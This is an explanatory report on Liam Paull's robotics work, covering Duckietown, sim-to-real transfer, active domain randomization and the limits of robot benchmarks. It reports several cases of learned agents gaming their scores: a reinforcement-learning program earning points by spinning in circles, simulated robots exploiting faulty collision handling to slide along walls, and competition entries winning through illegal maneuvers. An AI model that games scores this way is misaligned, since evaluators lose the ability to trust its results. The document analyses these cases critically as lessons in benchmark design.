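# Liam Paull on the reliability and generalization of deployed robots

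## Who Liam Paull is and what he has said in public

Liam Paull is a roboticist and an associate professor of computer science at the Université de Montréal. He is a member of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and co-founded Duckietown, a teaching and research platform in which small self-driving cars carry rubber ducks around a model town. Much of his research bears on the long-standing problem that robots often work worse outside the place where they were developed, and may not keep working in daily use after a successful demonstration.

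According to Mila's profile of him, *Liam Paull*, his 2013 doctorate at the University of New Brunswick dealt with robust and adaptive planning for underwater vehicles, which means, roughly, choosing a course that still works when conditions differ from what the planner assumed. He then joined the Marine Robotics Group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as a postdoctoral researcher, where he worked on simultaneous localization and mapping, in which a robot builds a map of an unknown place while working out its own position on that map. He later moved to MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, where he led a self-driving car project with funding from the Toyota Research Institute.

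Paull has taught in Montreal since about 2017. He co-leads the Montréal Robotics and Embodied AI Lab, whose stated aim is making "generalist robots and other embodied agents". (An embodied agent is an AI system that acts through a body.) The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) appointed him to one of its AI chairs in 2019. CIFAR's profile, *Liam Paull*, lists among his interests robot learning and uncertainty quantification in deep neural networks, which means estimating how far a network's output can be trusted. It also lists a 2023 award for early-career computer scientists in Canada.

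### How Duckietown began

In *When rubber duckies meet the road* (2022), an interview on Duckietown's website, Paull traced the idea for the project to about 2015. He, Andrea Censi and a few other researchers at MIT wanted more teaching experience, and since he had recently switched to a car project, they settled on a class about autonomous driving, which ran in the spring of 2016. According to the project's history on the same website, that first effort involved 24 students, more than 15 postdocs and five professors, and ended with a demonstration in a hockey rink before more than 3,000 visitors.

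MIT News' *Self-driving cars, meet rubber duckies* reported in April 2016 that the class's goal was a fleet of 50 robot taxis that could each navigate the model city with a single camera and no pre-programmed map. Each car cost $100 to $200 to build. Students had to trade computing power against sensor resolution and speed, and decide whether clever algorithms on cheap hardware beat simple algorithms on better hardware. Paull was already using the platform to prototype algorithms for the Toyota work. He told Boston.com, in a remark MIT News also carries, that there was "lots of research to do on a smaller scale" without the logistics of real autonomous vehicles.

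His second reason for small, cheap cars is that every student can have one. In the 2022 interview he argued that people learn robotics by getting their hands on a robot, and that students who share one, or can use it only at certain hours, never form the same bond with it, which he said could be love or hate depending on the day. *Duckietown*, a paper by Tani, Paull and colleagues on the first class, also presents giving every student a robot as a way to maximize active learning.

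The project then spread beyond MIT. In the autumn of 2017, Paull and colleagues in Zurich, Chicago and Taiwan taught a joint version of the class, with student groups that spanned continents. A competition for self-driving algorithms followed in December 2018 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and in 2021 the first run of an online course drew over 7,000 learners from more than 170 countries. According to Duckietown, the founders wanted a platform that was small and accessible yet preserved the scientific challenges of a full-scale robot. How well it preserves them is debatable, because a model road has no rain or impatient drivers. Good driving there is better evidence about the method being tested than about how a real car would perform.

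### The terms, with a small car as the example

A *policy* is the rule, often a neural network, that turns what a robot senses into what it does. A Duckietown car's policy turns camera images into wheel commands. If the car learned its policy, it learned from recorded driving or a simulator. The range of situations represented there, including the road layouts, the lighting and the positions of the ducks, is the *training distribution*.

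*Generalization* means performing well in situations that differ from those seen in training. Rearranging the same road tiles takes the car slightly outside its training distribution, while a real street would take it very far outside. Saying that a policy "generalizes" therefore conveys little without specifying which situations it was trained in and which new ones it can handle.

Paull has also studied whether a system can recognize that an input is unfamiliar. In *TOOD*, one of the recent papers on his Mila page, he, Mostafa Elaraby and Samer Nashed found that this ability decays as systems learn one task after another. The decay was only weakly related to how well a system still performed its earlier tasks, so a system could keep performing them well and still get worse at spotting unfamiliar inputs. The experiments used standard image datasets, not robots, so applying the findings to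 robots is an inference.

Engineers can build a driving program in two main ways. A *modular system* divides the work into separate parts. In the 2022 Robohub podcast *Duckietown Competition Spotlight with Dr Liam Paull*, Paull listed the usual parts as perception, state estimation, planning and control. In the small car, perception finds the lane markings in the image, state estimation uses them to work out the car's position and angle in its lane, planning picks a path, and control turns the path into wheel commands. An *end-to-end policy* is a single learned model that maps sensor input directly to actions. When a modular car leaves its lane, an engineer can check whether the position estimate or the plan was wrong, but an end-to-end policy may not contain any such estimate to check. Paull said that competitors had drifted from the modular approach toward the end-to-end one, and that it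 remained to be seen which did the task better.

A *foundation model* is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. *Foundation Models in Robotics*, a University of Cambridge notice for a reading-group talk, lists GPT (OpenAI's family of language models) and CLIP (a model that relates images to text) as examples. Such a model can serve as one part of a modular system, for instance to recognize objects, or as the core of an end-to-end policy. Paull's lab has worked with foundation models in several recent papers.

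### Why reliability is harder than a demonstration

*Reliability* means performing correctly over long use, including in rare situations. A short calculation, which does not come from Paull, illustrates how much harder this is for a robot than completing one good run.

Suppose a household robot must complete 20 steps to clear a table, and suppose each step succeeds or fails independently of the rest. If every step succeeds 95% of the time, the chance of completing all 20 is

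0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36,

or about 36%. At 99% per step the figure is about 82%. To finish the whole job 95% of the time, the robot would need to succeed at about 99.7% of its steps.

The 36% robot can still look good on film, because a video needs only one clean run and the robot has about a 74% chance of at least one in three attempts. The 82% robot is much better, but it can clear the table ten times in a row without a failure only about 13% of the time.

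This result depends quite a bit on the assumption that steps fail independently, and real failures often share a cause. If poor lighting caused all of them, the robot might complete every step on most evenings and almost none on the others, and it could then finish as many as 95% of its jobs. A robot that notices a failed step and gets one more independent try at it succeeds at 99.75% of its steps, so it finishes about 95% of its jobs with no improvement in its basic skill. This is one reason it matters whether a system can tell when something has gone wrong.

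Paull also said on the podcast, without giving figures, that autonomous vehicles had not fully arrived, but that what engineers had achieved was already remarkable given how many pieces have to work together and "how robust they all have to be". When it announced a research chair for the roboticist AJung Moon, McGill University noted that AI and robotics, unlike aviation and car manufacturing, lack widely adopted methods for evaluating the safety and performance of an entire system before deployment.

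### The public record and its weight

Paull has said little in public about these questions, mostly in short pieces. Two items matter besides the interviews and profiles above. *Training Robots in Simulators*, the abstract of a 2021 talk by Paull, describes the problem of training a robot in simulation and then running it in the real world. *The AI Driving Olympics at NeurIPS 2018* (Zilly, Tani and colleagues, 2019) reports on the first Duckietown competition, and Paull is the last of the paper's 17 authors.

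| Date | Item | Whose words | Weight as evidence of Paull's own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | MIT News article | Brief quotations from Paull | Good, but only on Duckietown's purpose |
| March 2019 | Zilly and colleagues, paper | 17 authors jointly | Moderate: a position he shares |
| 2021 | Paull, talk abstract | Paull, in prepared prose | Good on how he frames the problem, none on results |
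| 5 May 2022 | Duckietown interview | Paull, in conversation | Good on history and teaching, thin on research |
| 17 May 2022 | Robohub podcast | Paull, in conversation | The strongest single source |
| Undated | Mila and CIFAR profiles | Institutional prose | Career facts and topics only |
| Recent years | Papers listed by Mila | Paull and co-authors | Moderate on shared claims, weak on personal opinion |

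The podcast ranks first because Paull answers an interviewer's questions there at some length and takes positions on matters where roboticists disagree. The transcript misspells his surname and prints "singles" where he evidently said "signals", so an argument should not depend on a single word of it. Paull was also speaking as president of the foundation that runs the competition under discussion, which is a reason to give somewhat less weight to his praise for it, but not to his concessions about its weaknesses.

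Co-authored papers are harder to use as evidence of Paull's own views. Computer scientists often list the senior researcher last, and a researcher who signs a paper takes responsibility for its claims, but the order of names does not show who held a view most strongly or who wrote a given sentence. A view is easier to attribute to Paull when he has also expressed it himself. Zilly and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the ability of deep learning to outperform traditional methods on physical robots "remains largely unproven", and Paull said something similar in 2022. One can therefore attribute the view to him with fair confidence, at least up to that year.

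Robots built on foundation models have developed mostly since those interviews. Searches in English and French for 2023 to 2026 found no press interview, recorded talk or public post by Paull, so the evidence for his recent thinking is the papers. A seminar listing from NCRN, a Canadian robotics network, has the same title as the 2021 talk but no date or summary, and the network opened the session only to members. The software company Red Hat names him among the people in its documentary *Road to A.I.*, which is about the safety of self-driving cars. His remarks in the film would be worth adding to the record.

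### Robots in the public mind, and the question of AI risk

The closest Paull has come to commenting on fear of AI is his answer to a question on the podcast about the name Duckietown. He said that people tend to see robotics as scary, and that he thought Hollywood had something to do with it. In the popular picture he described, either a robot like the one in *Terminator* will come and kill you, or robots will take your job. Duckietown was made playful partly to "break this mold a little bit" and to appeal to people who aren't drawn to building something big, fast and frightening. He thought this had been "kind of successful".

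That was only part of the motivation, though, and perhaps a part that came later. In the same conversation, Paull said the ducks predate the project. Censi had been gathering videos to promote ICRA, a large robotics conference, and proposed putting a rubber duck in each one, partly for scale and partly to give the videos something in common. The branding caught on, and when the founders planned their class, ducks were the one fixed requirement, which Paull said "just sort of happened that way."

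The Hollywood remark is about who feels welcome in robotics. Paull did not say whether either fear was justified, and it would be a mistake to read the joke about killer robots as dismissing serious arguments about AI.

The searches found no statement by Paull on AI regulation or on catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI could do harm on the scale of a whole society. They did not cover the signature lists of open letters, so he may have signed one. Many roboticists never address these subjects in public, so the lack of a statement is weak evidence and doesn't show whether he is worried.

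Two of his co-authored papers address safety in a narrower sense, as the behavior of a particular machine at a particular task. *SHAPO*, also on his Mila page, proposes a training method for robots and other agents that learn by trial and error. The method makes them more cautious where they have little experience. *PerceptTwin* uses a language model to judge whether a robot's plan is correct and fits human preferences before the robot carries it out. This idea comes from research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend.

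## Training robots in simulation, from the 2021 talk to 2026

In reinforcement learning, a robot tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good results, and adjusts its policy to earn more. In the abstract of his 2021 talk, Paull called the method flexible and general but difficult to use on a physical robot, because learning is inefficient, every attempt costs money, and the world doesn't reset itself between attempts or necessarily supply a reward.

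In 2019, Paull's group trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a target on a table. Training took a million time steps, with at most 100 per attempt, so the arm made at least 10,000 attempts. If a real arm needed 10 seconds per attempt and a person needed another 20 to put the puck back, 10,000 attempts would take about 83 hours, assuming nothing broke. Somebody would also have to mount a camera over the table and write a program to measure how close the puck came to the target, because the arm's reward depends on that measurement.

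In a simulator, the puck's position is a number in the computer's memory, so a program can calculate the reward and put the puck back instantly. Engineers can also run many simulations in parallel, faster than real time, according to the Stanford course notes *Sim2Real Robot Learning*.

The drawback is the *sim-to-real gap*, the loss of performance when a policy trained in a simulator runs on a physical robot. If the simulated puck has too much friction, the arm learns to push too hard, and the real puck slides past the target. Training can worsen the effect of such inaccuracies because it reinforces anything that raises the score, including tricks that depend on the simulator's errors. In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), Kadian, Truong and colleagues found that simulated robots learning to navigate took shortcuts by sliding along walls, which was possible only because the simulator handled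 collisions badly.

### "Learn to Transfer" and "Learn to Generalize"

Paull named these two approaches to the gap in his abstract but didn't define them. Duckietown's teaching page *Simulation and Sim-to-real* probably explains what he meant. It divides the methods into those that explicitly model the differences between simulator and reality, and those that train a policy to be robust to them. Matching the first to "Learn to Transfer" and the second to "Learn to Generalize" is an inference, though his papers fit it well.

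Paull co-wrote *A Data-Efficient Framework for Training and Sim-to-Real Transfer of Navigation Policies* (2018) with Bharadhwaj, Wang and Bengio. He and his co-authors later classed it as domain adversarial transfer. Such methods use simulated and real data to learn a mapping between the two domains, for example with a network trained to distinguish simulated data from real data. *Domain randomization* aims for generalization instead, by varying a simulator's physics or appearance during training so that the policy does not depend on one setting. This kind of transfer needs data from the place where the robot will work, while randomization needs only a reasonable guess at how much that place might vary.

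### Active domain randomization

Ordinary domain randomization picks the simulator's settings at random before each attempt, with every value in a chosen range equally likely. In *Active Domain Randomization* (2019), Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, with Paull as last author, argued that this wastes training on settings that teach the policy little. They first tested the idea on a simulated spacecraft that must land softly. Its engine strength could range from 8 to 20, with a default of 13, and weaker engines made landing harder. A policy trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did better across the full range than one trained on all of it.

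Engineers rarely know in advance which settings will be hard, so the method looks for them during training. A group of 10 or 15 small search programs proposes settings, and a term in their update rule pushes them apart so that they don't all converge on the same proposal. The current policy then attempts the task twice, once with the proposed settings and once with the defaults. A neural network called a discriminator examines the recorded movements and estimates the probability *D* that they came from the altered simulator. The search program's reward is

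log *D*,

which is zero when the discriminator is certain and about −0.69 when it can do no better than a coin flip. The search therefore favors settings in which the policy moves unusually, and the policy trains on those. As the policy improves there, its movements become harder to distinguish from normal ones, the reward falls, and the search moves elsewhere. For the spacecraft, the proposals were roughly uniform for the first 650,000 steps, then concentrated on strong engines until about step 800,000, and then shifted to weak ones.

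Unusual movement is only a proxy for difficulty, however. A policy might move differently on a slippery table and still succeed. A more serious problem is that an impossible task also produces unusual movement, however long the training lasts. In their initial experiments, Mehta and colleagues let the engine strength go as low as 6. The proposals clustered where a soft landing was almost impossible, and the resulting policies were poor, so the group narrowed the range. They presented such clustering as a useful warning that an engineer can get before touching a real robot. It is also a reason to doubt that the method can work without somebody who knows which range is sensible.

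The harder tests used robot arms. For the puck task, the group varied friction and damping between 67% and 100% of their default values in training, then tested the arm at 50% to 67%, where the puck slides further. Active randomization beat uniform randomization in all but one of the test regions, and its results varied less. In another task, a four-jointed arm had to touch a point while eight joint settings varied, too many for a person to guess which combinations were hard. Policies trained with active randomization performed better and more consistently than those trained with uniform randomization, which gave erratic results.

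Mehta and colleagues then moved the policies to real arms without further training. They changed the puck's friction and the motors' torque by hand, and ran 125 trials per method in each condition. The active method performed about as well as uniform randomization or better, and its results varied less. The result is modest, and the 125 trials came from only five trained policies per method, so they give limited evidence of how training runs differ. The smaller variation may still matter more than the average, since someone who deploys a robot usually has to use a single trained policy.

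OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) uses the same initials, ADR, for *automatic* domain randomization. OpenAI's method gradually widens the randomization ranges, while the method from Paull's group searches within fixed ranges.

### What makes a simulator useful

Randomization helps a policy cope with a flawed simulator, but doesn't show how flawed the simulator is. In *On Assessing the Value of Simulation for Robotics*, Paull and Courchesne recalled an old complaint among roboticists that "simulators are doomed to succeed", meaning roughly that too many things work in them. Paull is the first and corresponding author of the two-page text, so it is close to his own views. He and Courchesne argued that roboticists often confuse using a simulator to predict how well a robot will perform with using it to help the robot learn.

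They objected to judging a simulator by sending the same commands to the simulated and real robots and comparing their sensor readings. They argued that this lumps together errors in physics, surroundings and images, and requires accuracy that the task may not need. A simulation of a small car following a lane, for example, needs realistic lane markings but could do without realistic trees.

Courchesne, Censi and Paull developed this into a full paper, *On Assessing the Usefulness of Proxy Domains* (2021). A proxy domain is any stand-in for the place where the robot will work, such as a simulator or a model town. Their main measure of prediction is whether policies rank in the same order in the proxy as in reality. In a made-up example of why order matters, two policies, A and B, drive a small car and are scored by the number of seconds before it leaves its lane. One simulator draws the lane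 markings too brightly and another too dimly.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real car | 20 s | 45 s | B |
| Bright simulator | 58 s | 50 s | A |
| Dim simulator | 5 s | 15 s | B |

The bright simulator's errors add up to 43 seconds (38 for A and 5 for B) and the dim simulator's to 45, so the bright one is slightly more accurate by total error. But an engineer who relied on it would put A, the worse policy, on the car. A may do worse on the real road because it depends on crisp markings that the road lacks.

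The measure, which Courchesne and colleagues named proxy relative predictivity value, captures this difference. For each ordered pair of policies *i* and *j*, let α be 1 if *i* beats *j*, 0 if *j* beats *i*, and 0.5 if neither is better on every score that matters. Then add up the disagreements between simulator and reality:

Σ |α(simulator) − α(reality)|.

The bright simulator gets 2, because its wrong order counts twice, once for A against B and once for B against A. The dim simulator gets 0, a perfect score. That may still be little help in deciding whether either policy is good enough to deploy, and the score depends on which policies are compared. Two nearly equal policies can also swap places by chance, and Courchesne and colleagues acknowledged that a practical version would have to deal with random variation between trials.

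They tested the measure on ten lane-following programs from the AI Driving Olympics, the Duckietown competition, scoring each program by distance and survival time. When they made the simulated car pull to one side by varying amounts, the measure was best with no pull, which matched the calibrated real car, and got steadily worse as the pull increased in either direction. The measure also suggested that the competition's simulator blurred the camera image too much.

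They measure a simulator's value for training by the number of real examples it saves. They trained a small car to copy an expert's driving, first from real examples alone and then after initial training in simulators with the camera tilted at three different angles. The driving score was the number of seconds driven out of 60, minus penalties for leaving the lane.

| Camera angle in simulator | Score on real car before real examples | Real examples needed | Real examples saved |
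|---|---|---|---|
| 3° | 4.0 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 19° | 47.4 | 250 | 8,750 |
| 35° | 5.4 | 750 | 8,250 |
| No simulator | 0 | 9,000 | – |

In the 3° and 35° rows, training in simulation cut the need for real examples by about nine-tenths, even though both policies failed almost at once on the real car. Anyone judging the simulators by that test would have rejected them. The experiment covers one task and one learning algorithm on a very small map, so the size of the saving may not carry over to other robots. The broader finding, that a simulator can be useful for training even when it predicts real performance poorly, seems more likely to carry over.

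Measuring how many real examples a simulator saves requires collecting enough of them to train without it, which is the work the simulator was meant to avoid. Checking its rankings also requires trials on the real robot. This effort makes most sense for a simulator that many people will reuse or that an engineer can improve. Kadian and colleagues, whose work the paper builds on, raised the correlation between simulated and real success from 0.18 to 0.844 by tuning their simulator's settings.

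*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses simulated trials to supplement real ones. If simulated and real results correlate well, many simulated trials can narrow the uncertainty left by a few real trials, even when the simulator's average score is wrong.

### Compounding errors and self-play

The recent paper closest to the 2021 talk is *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026), a paper about self-driving cars with Paull as the last of nine authors. It addresses a weakness of behavior cloning, the usual method of training an end-to-end policy to copy recorded human driving. Human drivers rarely drift toward the edge of the road, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. Once a policy makes a small steering error, it is in a less familiar situation, steers less accurately, and drifts further.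 These *compounding errors* are easy to miss when engineers test a policy on recordings, because each new frame shows the car back where the human driver put it. Rowe and colleagues argue that collecting more human driving data doesn't by itself solve the problem.

Their remedy is to let the policy make mistakes in a simulator and learn what to do next. They built a simulator called Gigapixel, which draws vehicles as boxes, lane markings as flat strips and traffic lights as small spheres. It can process 50,000 agent steps (updates of a single vehicle) per second on one graphics processor. Each step covers a tenth of a second, so Gigapixel can simulate nearly an hour and a half of driving every second.

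Even so, reinforcement learning from images would have been too slow with a large network, so they first trained a small "teacher" network that receives the exact positions of lanes and vehicles as numbers. The teacher learned by self-play, in which copies of the same policy control nearly all the vehicles and learn from interacting with one another. This stage follows *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, in which Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy over 1.6 billion simulated kilometers.

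A larger "student" network then drove from Gigapixel's images. Wherever the student drove, including toward the edge of the road, the teacher supplied the path it would itself take over the next four seconds, and the student learned to match that path. This technique, called DAgger (dataset aggregation), gives the student the examples of recovery that human recordings lack. In a comparison using a smaller network, DAgger reached a given driving score in about 3,000 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning from images. Training the final students for 150 million steps still took 36 hours on eight processors. That is about 1,200 steps per second, far below the headline speed, because most of the computing no longer goes into drawing images.

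To bridge the sim-to-real gap, Rowe and colleagues froze the part of the network that plans and retrained only the part that interprets images. They trained that part on pairs of images, each a real photograph and Gigapixel's drawing of the same scene, and required it to represent both in the same way. Without that requirement, one policy's score on the HUGSIM benchmark fell from 33.2 to 18.5. If Paull's 2021 terms are read as suggested above, the paper combines the two approaches, using self-play for generalization and paired images for transfer.

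### How far the scores are from the road

HUGSIM rebuilds recorded streets as realistic 3D scenes, in which the policy's actions determine what its cameras show next. Its score combines progress along the route with safety and comfort. In NAVSIM-v2, the policy plans from real or altered camera views, and software simulates each plan without letting the policy react. Rowe and colleagues tested a simple planner, which outputs one path, and a fuller one, which proposes 64 paths and picks the best. Higher scores are better, with a maximum of 100.

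| Planner and training | HUGSIM | NAVSIM-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, human driving | 20.7 | 25.5 |
| Simple, self-play | 33.2 | 29.5 |
| Full, human driving | 35.7 | 48.3 |
| Full, human driving plus simulated recoveries | 38.1 | 54.7 |
| Full, self-play | 38.5 | 50.1 |

Self-play greatly improved the simple planner but only slightly improved the full one. Training on human driving plus simulated recoveries came within half a point of self-play on HUGSIM and beat it on NAVSIM-v2. However, Rowe and colleagues point out that the creators of those recoveries selected them for high scores on NAVSIM-v2's own metric.

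The NAVSIM-v2 results fit the diagnosis of compounding errors fairly well. From positions shifted away from the human driver's path, the full self-play planner scored 63.5, against 59.4 for its counterpart trained on human driving. From ordinary positions it did worse, 77.8 against 80.9. A separate comparison on HUGSIM suggests that most of the improvement came from practicing recovery, which doesn't require self-play, despite the emphasis on self-play in the paper's title. The simple planner scored 18.6 with behavior cloning in Gigapixel, 30.1 when one student vehicle learned from its own mistakes, and 33.2 with self-play.

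The system still used recorded human drives for the starting positions, the destinations and the basis for the speed limits, but no policy trained by self-play had to copy a human path.

None of these tests put a car on a road. On HUGSIM, the best policy completed only about half of its route on average. In the most hostile scenarios, the full self-play planner scored 21.6, against 32.5 for the one trained on human driving. Rowe and colleagues explain that the human-trained planner tended to drive fast enough to escape aggressive cars, while the self-play planner gave way and often got stuck. Across the whole benchmark, the self-play planner hit things at a lower average speed, 1.95 meters per second against 5.27. That supports their view that it drives more safely, but a car that gets stuck in traffic isn't ready for use. They also acknowledge that Gigapixel cannot represent debris, unusual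 obstacles, weather or lighting, which help make real roads difficult.

The number of tests matters too. HUGSIM's evaluation used 345 scenarios. If a policy passed every one, and the scenarios were a fair sample of some kind of driving, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.9% per scenario, by a standard statistical bound at 95% confidence. At that rate, a car that met 100 comparable situations a day would fail almost once a day on average.

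## What robot competitions measure, from 2018 to 2026

Paull gave his fullest account of how to test robots on the Robohub podcast in May 2022. He said that much robotics research is done in one laboratory with a very particular setup, which makes it hard for others to reproduce. He wanted a standard test that almost anyone could afford to take. Duckietown's roads are made of yoga mats and duct tape, and its signs are printed, so a group anywhere can build the same town and compare its programs with other people's.

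Paull also wanted machine learning researchers to try their algorithms on a physical robot, where details they may never have considered matter. One is latency, the delay between sensing and acting. If a small car moves at 40 centimeters per second and its program takes a fifth of a second to respond, the car travels 8 centimeters between taking a picture and acting on it. Signals also arrive out of sync, and friction and wheel slip keep the car from going exactly where its motors should take it. Paull thought this taught competitors how hard robots are to build and why the progress of full-size autonomous vehicles was so remarkable.

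### Overfitting to the course

When the interviewer suggested that a program could work on one course and fail on another, Paull called this "the central challenge in building robot competitions". He said it is very difficult to design a competition that nobody can win by overfitting to its setup. *Overfitting to a benchmark* means scoring well by exploiting the details of one test, without having the general ability the test is meant to measure. This concern is in tension with his wish for a standard test, because the precise specifications that make results comparable also give competitors fixed details to exploit.

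The first AI Driving Olympics, in 2018, had three tasks: following a lane, following a lane with obstacles, and dispatching a fleet of taxis to customers. Zilly and colleagues report about 2,000 submissions from around 110 people, nearly all for plain lane following, so the final covered only that task. The main score was the median distance traveled over five runs. The tie-breakers were survival time, distance from the center of the lane, and time spent outside the permitted area.

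At first, the distance score counted speed and ignored progress along the lane. One program trained by reinforcement learning earned a high score by spinning in a circle. The organizers could fix that by changing the formula. The simulated qualifying round used only one map, which was a less obvious weakness, and Zilly and colleagues thought some finalists had overfitted to the simulator.

The five programs that did best in simulation then each drove real cars from five starting positions. A tile is a section of road about 60 centimeters long.

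| Finalist | Type of program | Tiles driven in each round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei Gao | Modular | 1, 1, 1, 12, 3 | 18 |
| Jon Plante | Modular | 2, 0, 3, 1, 3 | 9 |
| SAIC Moscow | Learned estimate of heading, simple controller | 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 7 |
| Vincent Mai | Modular | 1, 0, 2, 1, 2 | 6 |
| JetBrains | Learned, from filtered images to commands | 2, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 4 |

Zilly and colleagues give Mai's total as 9, but the rounds add up to 6. In 24 of the 25 runs, the car covered three tiles or fewer, less than two meters. Zilly and colleagues blamed differences such as the lighting and the cheering crowd. Mai also found that motor settings chosen on one car did not carry over to the car used in the final.

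The organizers already had a lane-following program that had worked on real cars since 2016, but it did poorly in the simulator. The qualifying round would therefore have rejected it, although the round let through five programs that mostly didn't work. Zilly and colleagues had no measure of the gap between simulated and real scores, and acknowledged that competitors had too little opportunity to test on hardware.

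### Hidden tests and rising levels

Zilly and colleagues concluded that the competition badly needed hidden tests. By 2022, according to Paull, competitors could see their full results on one set of trials, but the organizers ranked them on another, hidden set. This stops people from tuning a program to the trials that count, but it doesn't help much if the hidden trials closely resemble the visible ones.

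For that year, Paull planned a series of increasingly complex levels, each with a passing score. Earlier editions had two or three separate challenges, and competitors could tune a program for each. He hoped the levels would push people toward one general-purpose program that did reasonably well in many environments. He called the plan the organizers' "next attempt", which suggests he didn't consider the problem solved.

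A fair ranking also requires the same program to get roughly the same result twice. Paull and his colleagues tested this in *Integrated Benchmarking and Design for Reproducible and Accessible Evaluation of Robotic Agents* (Tani, Daniele et al., 2020), using automated model towns in Zurich and Chicago where cameras on small towers track the cars. In nine runs of one program on one car, the car's distance from the center of the lane had a standard deviation of 1.3 centimeters. Across three supposedly identical cars it was 3.4 centimeters, and across the two towns, with six runs in each, it was 2.5 centimeters.

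A difference of a centimeter or two between competitors may therefore come only from the cars they were given. Tani and colleagues recommended testing every program on several cars and in several places, which also rewards programs that can cope with variation. They used one simple lane-following program in their experiment and did not compare its real performance with a simulated score.

### Modular and learned systems

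Paull argued that Duckietown's specifications are so exact that a well-engineered program with very little learning will be hard to beat there. Learned systems should have the advantage when conditions vary, because they ought to be more robust and generalize more smoothly to new environments. A competition that rewards only the fastest car on a known course would miss that advantage, and he doubted that speed was the best thing to measure. He said that students found machine learning more appealing, but he left open which approach was better at the task.

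The 2018 final slightly favors modular systems, though most of the winner's margin came from one lucky or unusually good run. The 2019 results provide better evidence. The JetBrains team had come last in 2018 with a policy trained in the simulator, but three of its members won in 2019 with a network that copied recorded driving. They described the results in *Imitation Learning Approach for AI Driving Olympics Trained on Real-world and Simulation* (Sazanovich, Chaika and colleagues, 2020), which compares the total tiles driven by the network, by versions trained on less varied data, and by a classical controller that the organizers supplied.

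| Program | Simulator | Real practice track | Real final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, simulated data only | 11.51 | 2.48 | – |
| Learned, simulated and real data | 9.71 | 19.28 | 30 |
| Learned, real data only | 8.84 | 15.75 | 9 |
| Classical controller | 6.83 | 11.36 | 10 |

The time limits differed, so the numbers are comparable only within a column. The simulator's bottom three programs finished in the same order on the practice track. The only error in the simulator's ranking was that it placed first the policy trained only in simulation, which came last on the real track. The simulated trials used a map that none of the policies had seen in training, so testing on a hidden map would not have been enough to reveal the problem.

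The final was held in an environment the competitors had not seen, where Paull expected learning to help. The winning network drove three times as far as the classical controller. This fits his argument, but each program had only two runs, and most of the margin came from the second, in which the network drove 19 tiles and the controller 2. The controller was also the organizers' sample program. Zilly and colleagues had wanted such samples to be easy to beat, so it was probably not the well-engineered rival Paull had in mind. The network trained only on real data did no better than the controller, which suggests that variety in the training data mattered more than learning itself.

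Later results don't settle the question either. Duckietown's *AI Driving Olympics 5th edition* (2020) lists "Bea Baselines", apparently the organizers' own sample entry, in first place in the task of following a lane among pedestrians. But Duckietown's *Sim2Real Transfer of Multi-Agent Policies for Self-Driving* describes learned policies for several cars at once that did significantly better on real cars than a rule-based program.

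With 13 others, Paull also co-wrote *Driving SMARTS Competition at NeurIPS 2022* (Rasouli, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2023), a report on a simulated contest for full-size cars held in 2022 and designed around differences between training and test conditions. The report describes 128 scenarios, from cruising to turning at a junction without traffic lights. The ranking depended first on how many scenarios a program completed, and the top two programs got their scores through sudden swerves, hard braking and illegal maneuvers. The third-place program completed a comparable number and drove much more like a person. It combined a learned prediction of what other vehicles would do with a conventional planner, and Rasouli and colleagues judged it the more successful solution overall.

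They took this as evidence against purely learned driving. That inference is doubtful because the top two programs also contained hand-written rules. The contest is better evidence that competitors will sacrifice whatever the main score leaves out, even when the organizers have thought hard about variety.

In 57 of the scenarios, the surrounding traffic replayed recordings of real drivers, and all three winning programs failed about half of these. Rear-end collisions were the most common problem. Some of those failures were probably due more to the test than to the driving, because a recorded car cannot brake for a cautious one in front of it.

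### LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus

LIBERO is a simulated test for robot arms with 40 household-style tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. Researchers often use it to compare vision-language-action models, which take images and an instruction and output robot movements. In November 2026, *GenPA* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported 99.10% success on LIBERO for a policy built from an image generator.

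Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) made 10,030 variants of the LIBERO tasks for *LIBERO-Plus*. They changed the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting position, the lighting, the background, the layout of objects or the wording of the instruction, or added noise to the images. Models that scored about 95% on the original tasks fell below 30% under some of these changes. One model, π0, fell from 94.2% to 15.8% when the camera's viewpoint changed and to 6.6% when the arm started in a different position.

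Some of the changes that Fei and colleagues call modest doubled the camera's distance, which an arm in a factory may never face. Their experiments with instructions are stronger evidence of overfitting. One model did about as well on one group of tasks when its instruction was left blank. When they asked for tomato sauce in a scene where the training task had been to pick up alphabet soup, models tended to go for the soup. The models had apparently learned which movement went with which scene, and a test that always paired the two could not distinguish that from following instructions.

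More recent models do much better. Deng and colleagues tested seven of them on LIBERO-Plus without training any on the altered tasks. The table gives success rates in percent. The LIBERO scores for all models except GenPA come from the models' developers.

| Model | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus, overall | Camera | Starting position | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenPA | 99.1 | 83.8 | 81.8 | 67.9 | 98.0 |
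| Cosmos Policy | 98.5 | 85.6 | 80.2 | 65.0 | 99.1 |
| ImageWAM | 98.4 | 82.1 | 79.4 | 50.2 | 97.6 |
| Fast-WAM | 97.6 | 70.2 | 46.4 | 72.4 | 97.1 |
| VLANeXt | 97.4 | 83.6 | 89.5 | 62.8 | 95.1 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 85.9 | 72.2 | 79.6 | 96.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.8 | 71.8 | 64.7 | 28.3 | 95.4 |

The seven models' LIBERO scores span little more than two points and are a poor guide to which model copes best with change. Of the 21 pairs of models, 9 rank in the opposite order on LIBERO-Plus. π0.5 has the best overall result on LIBERO-Plus but comes second to last on LIBERO. Choosing between two of these seven models by their LIBERO scores would be only slightly better than choosing at random.

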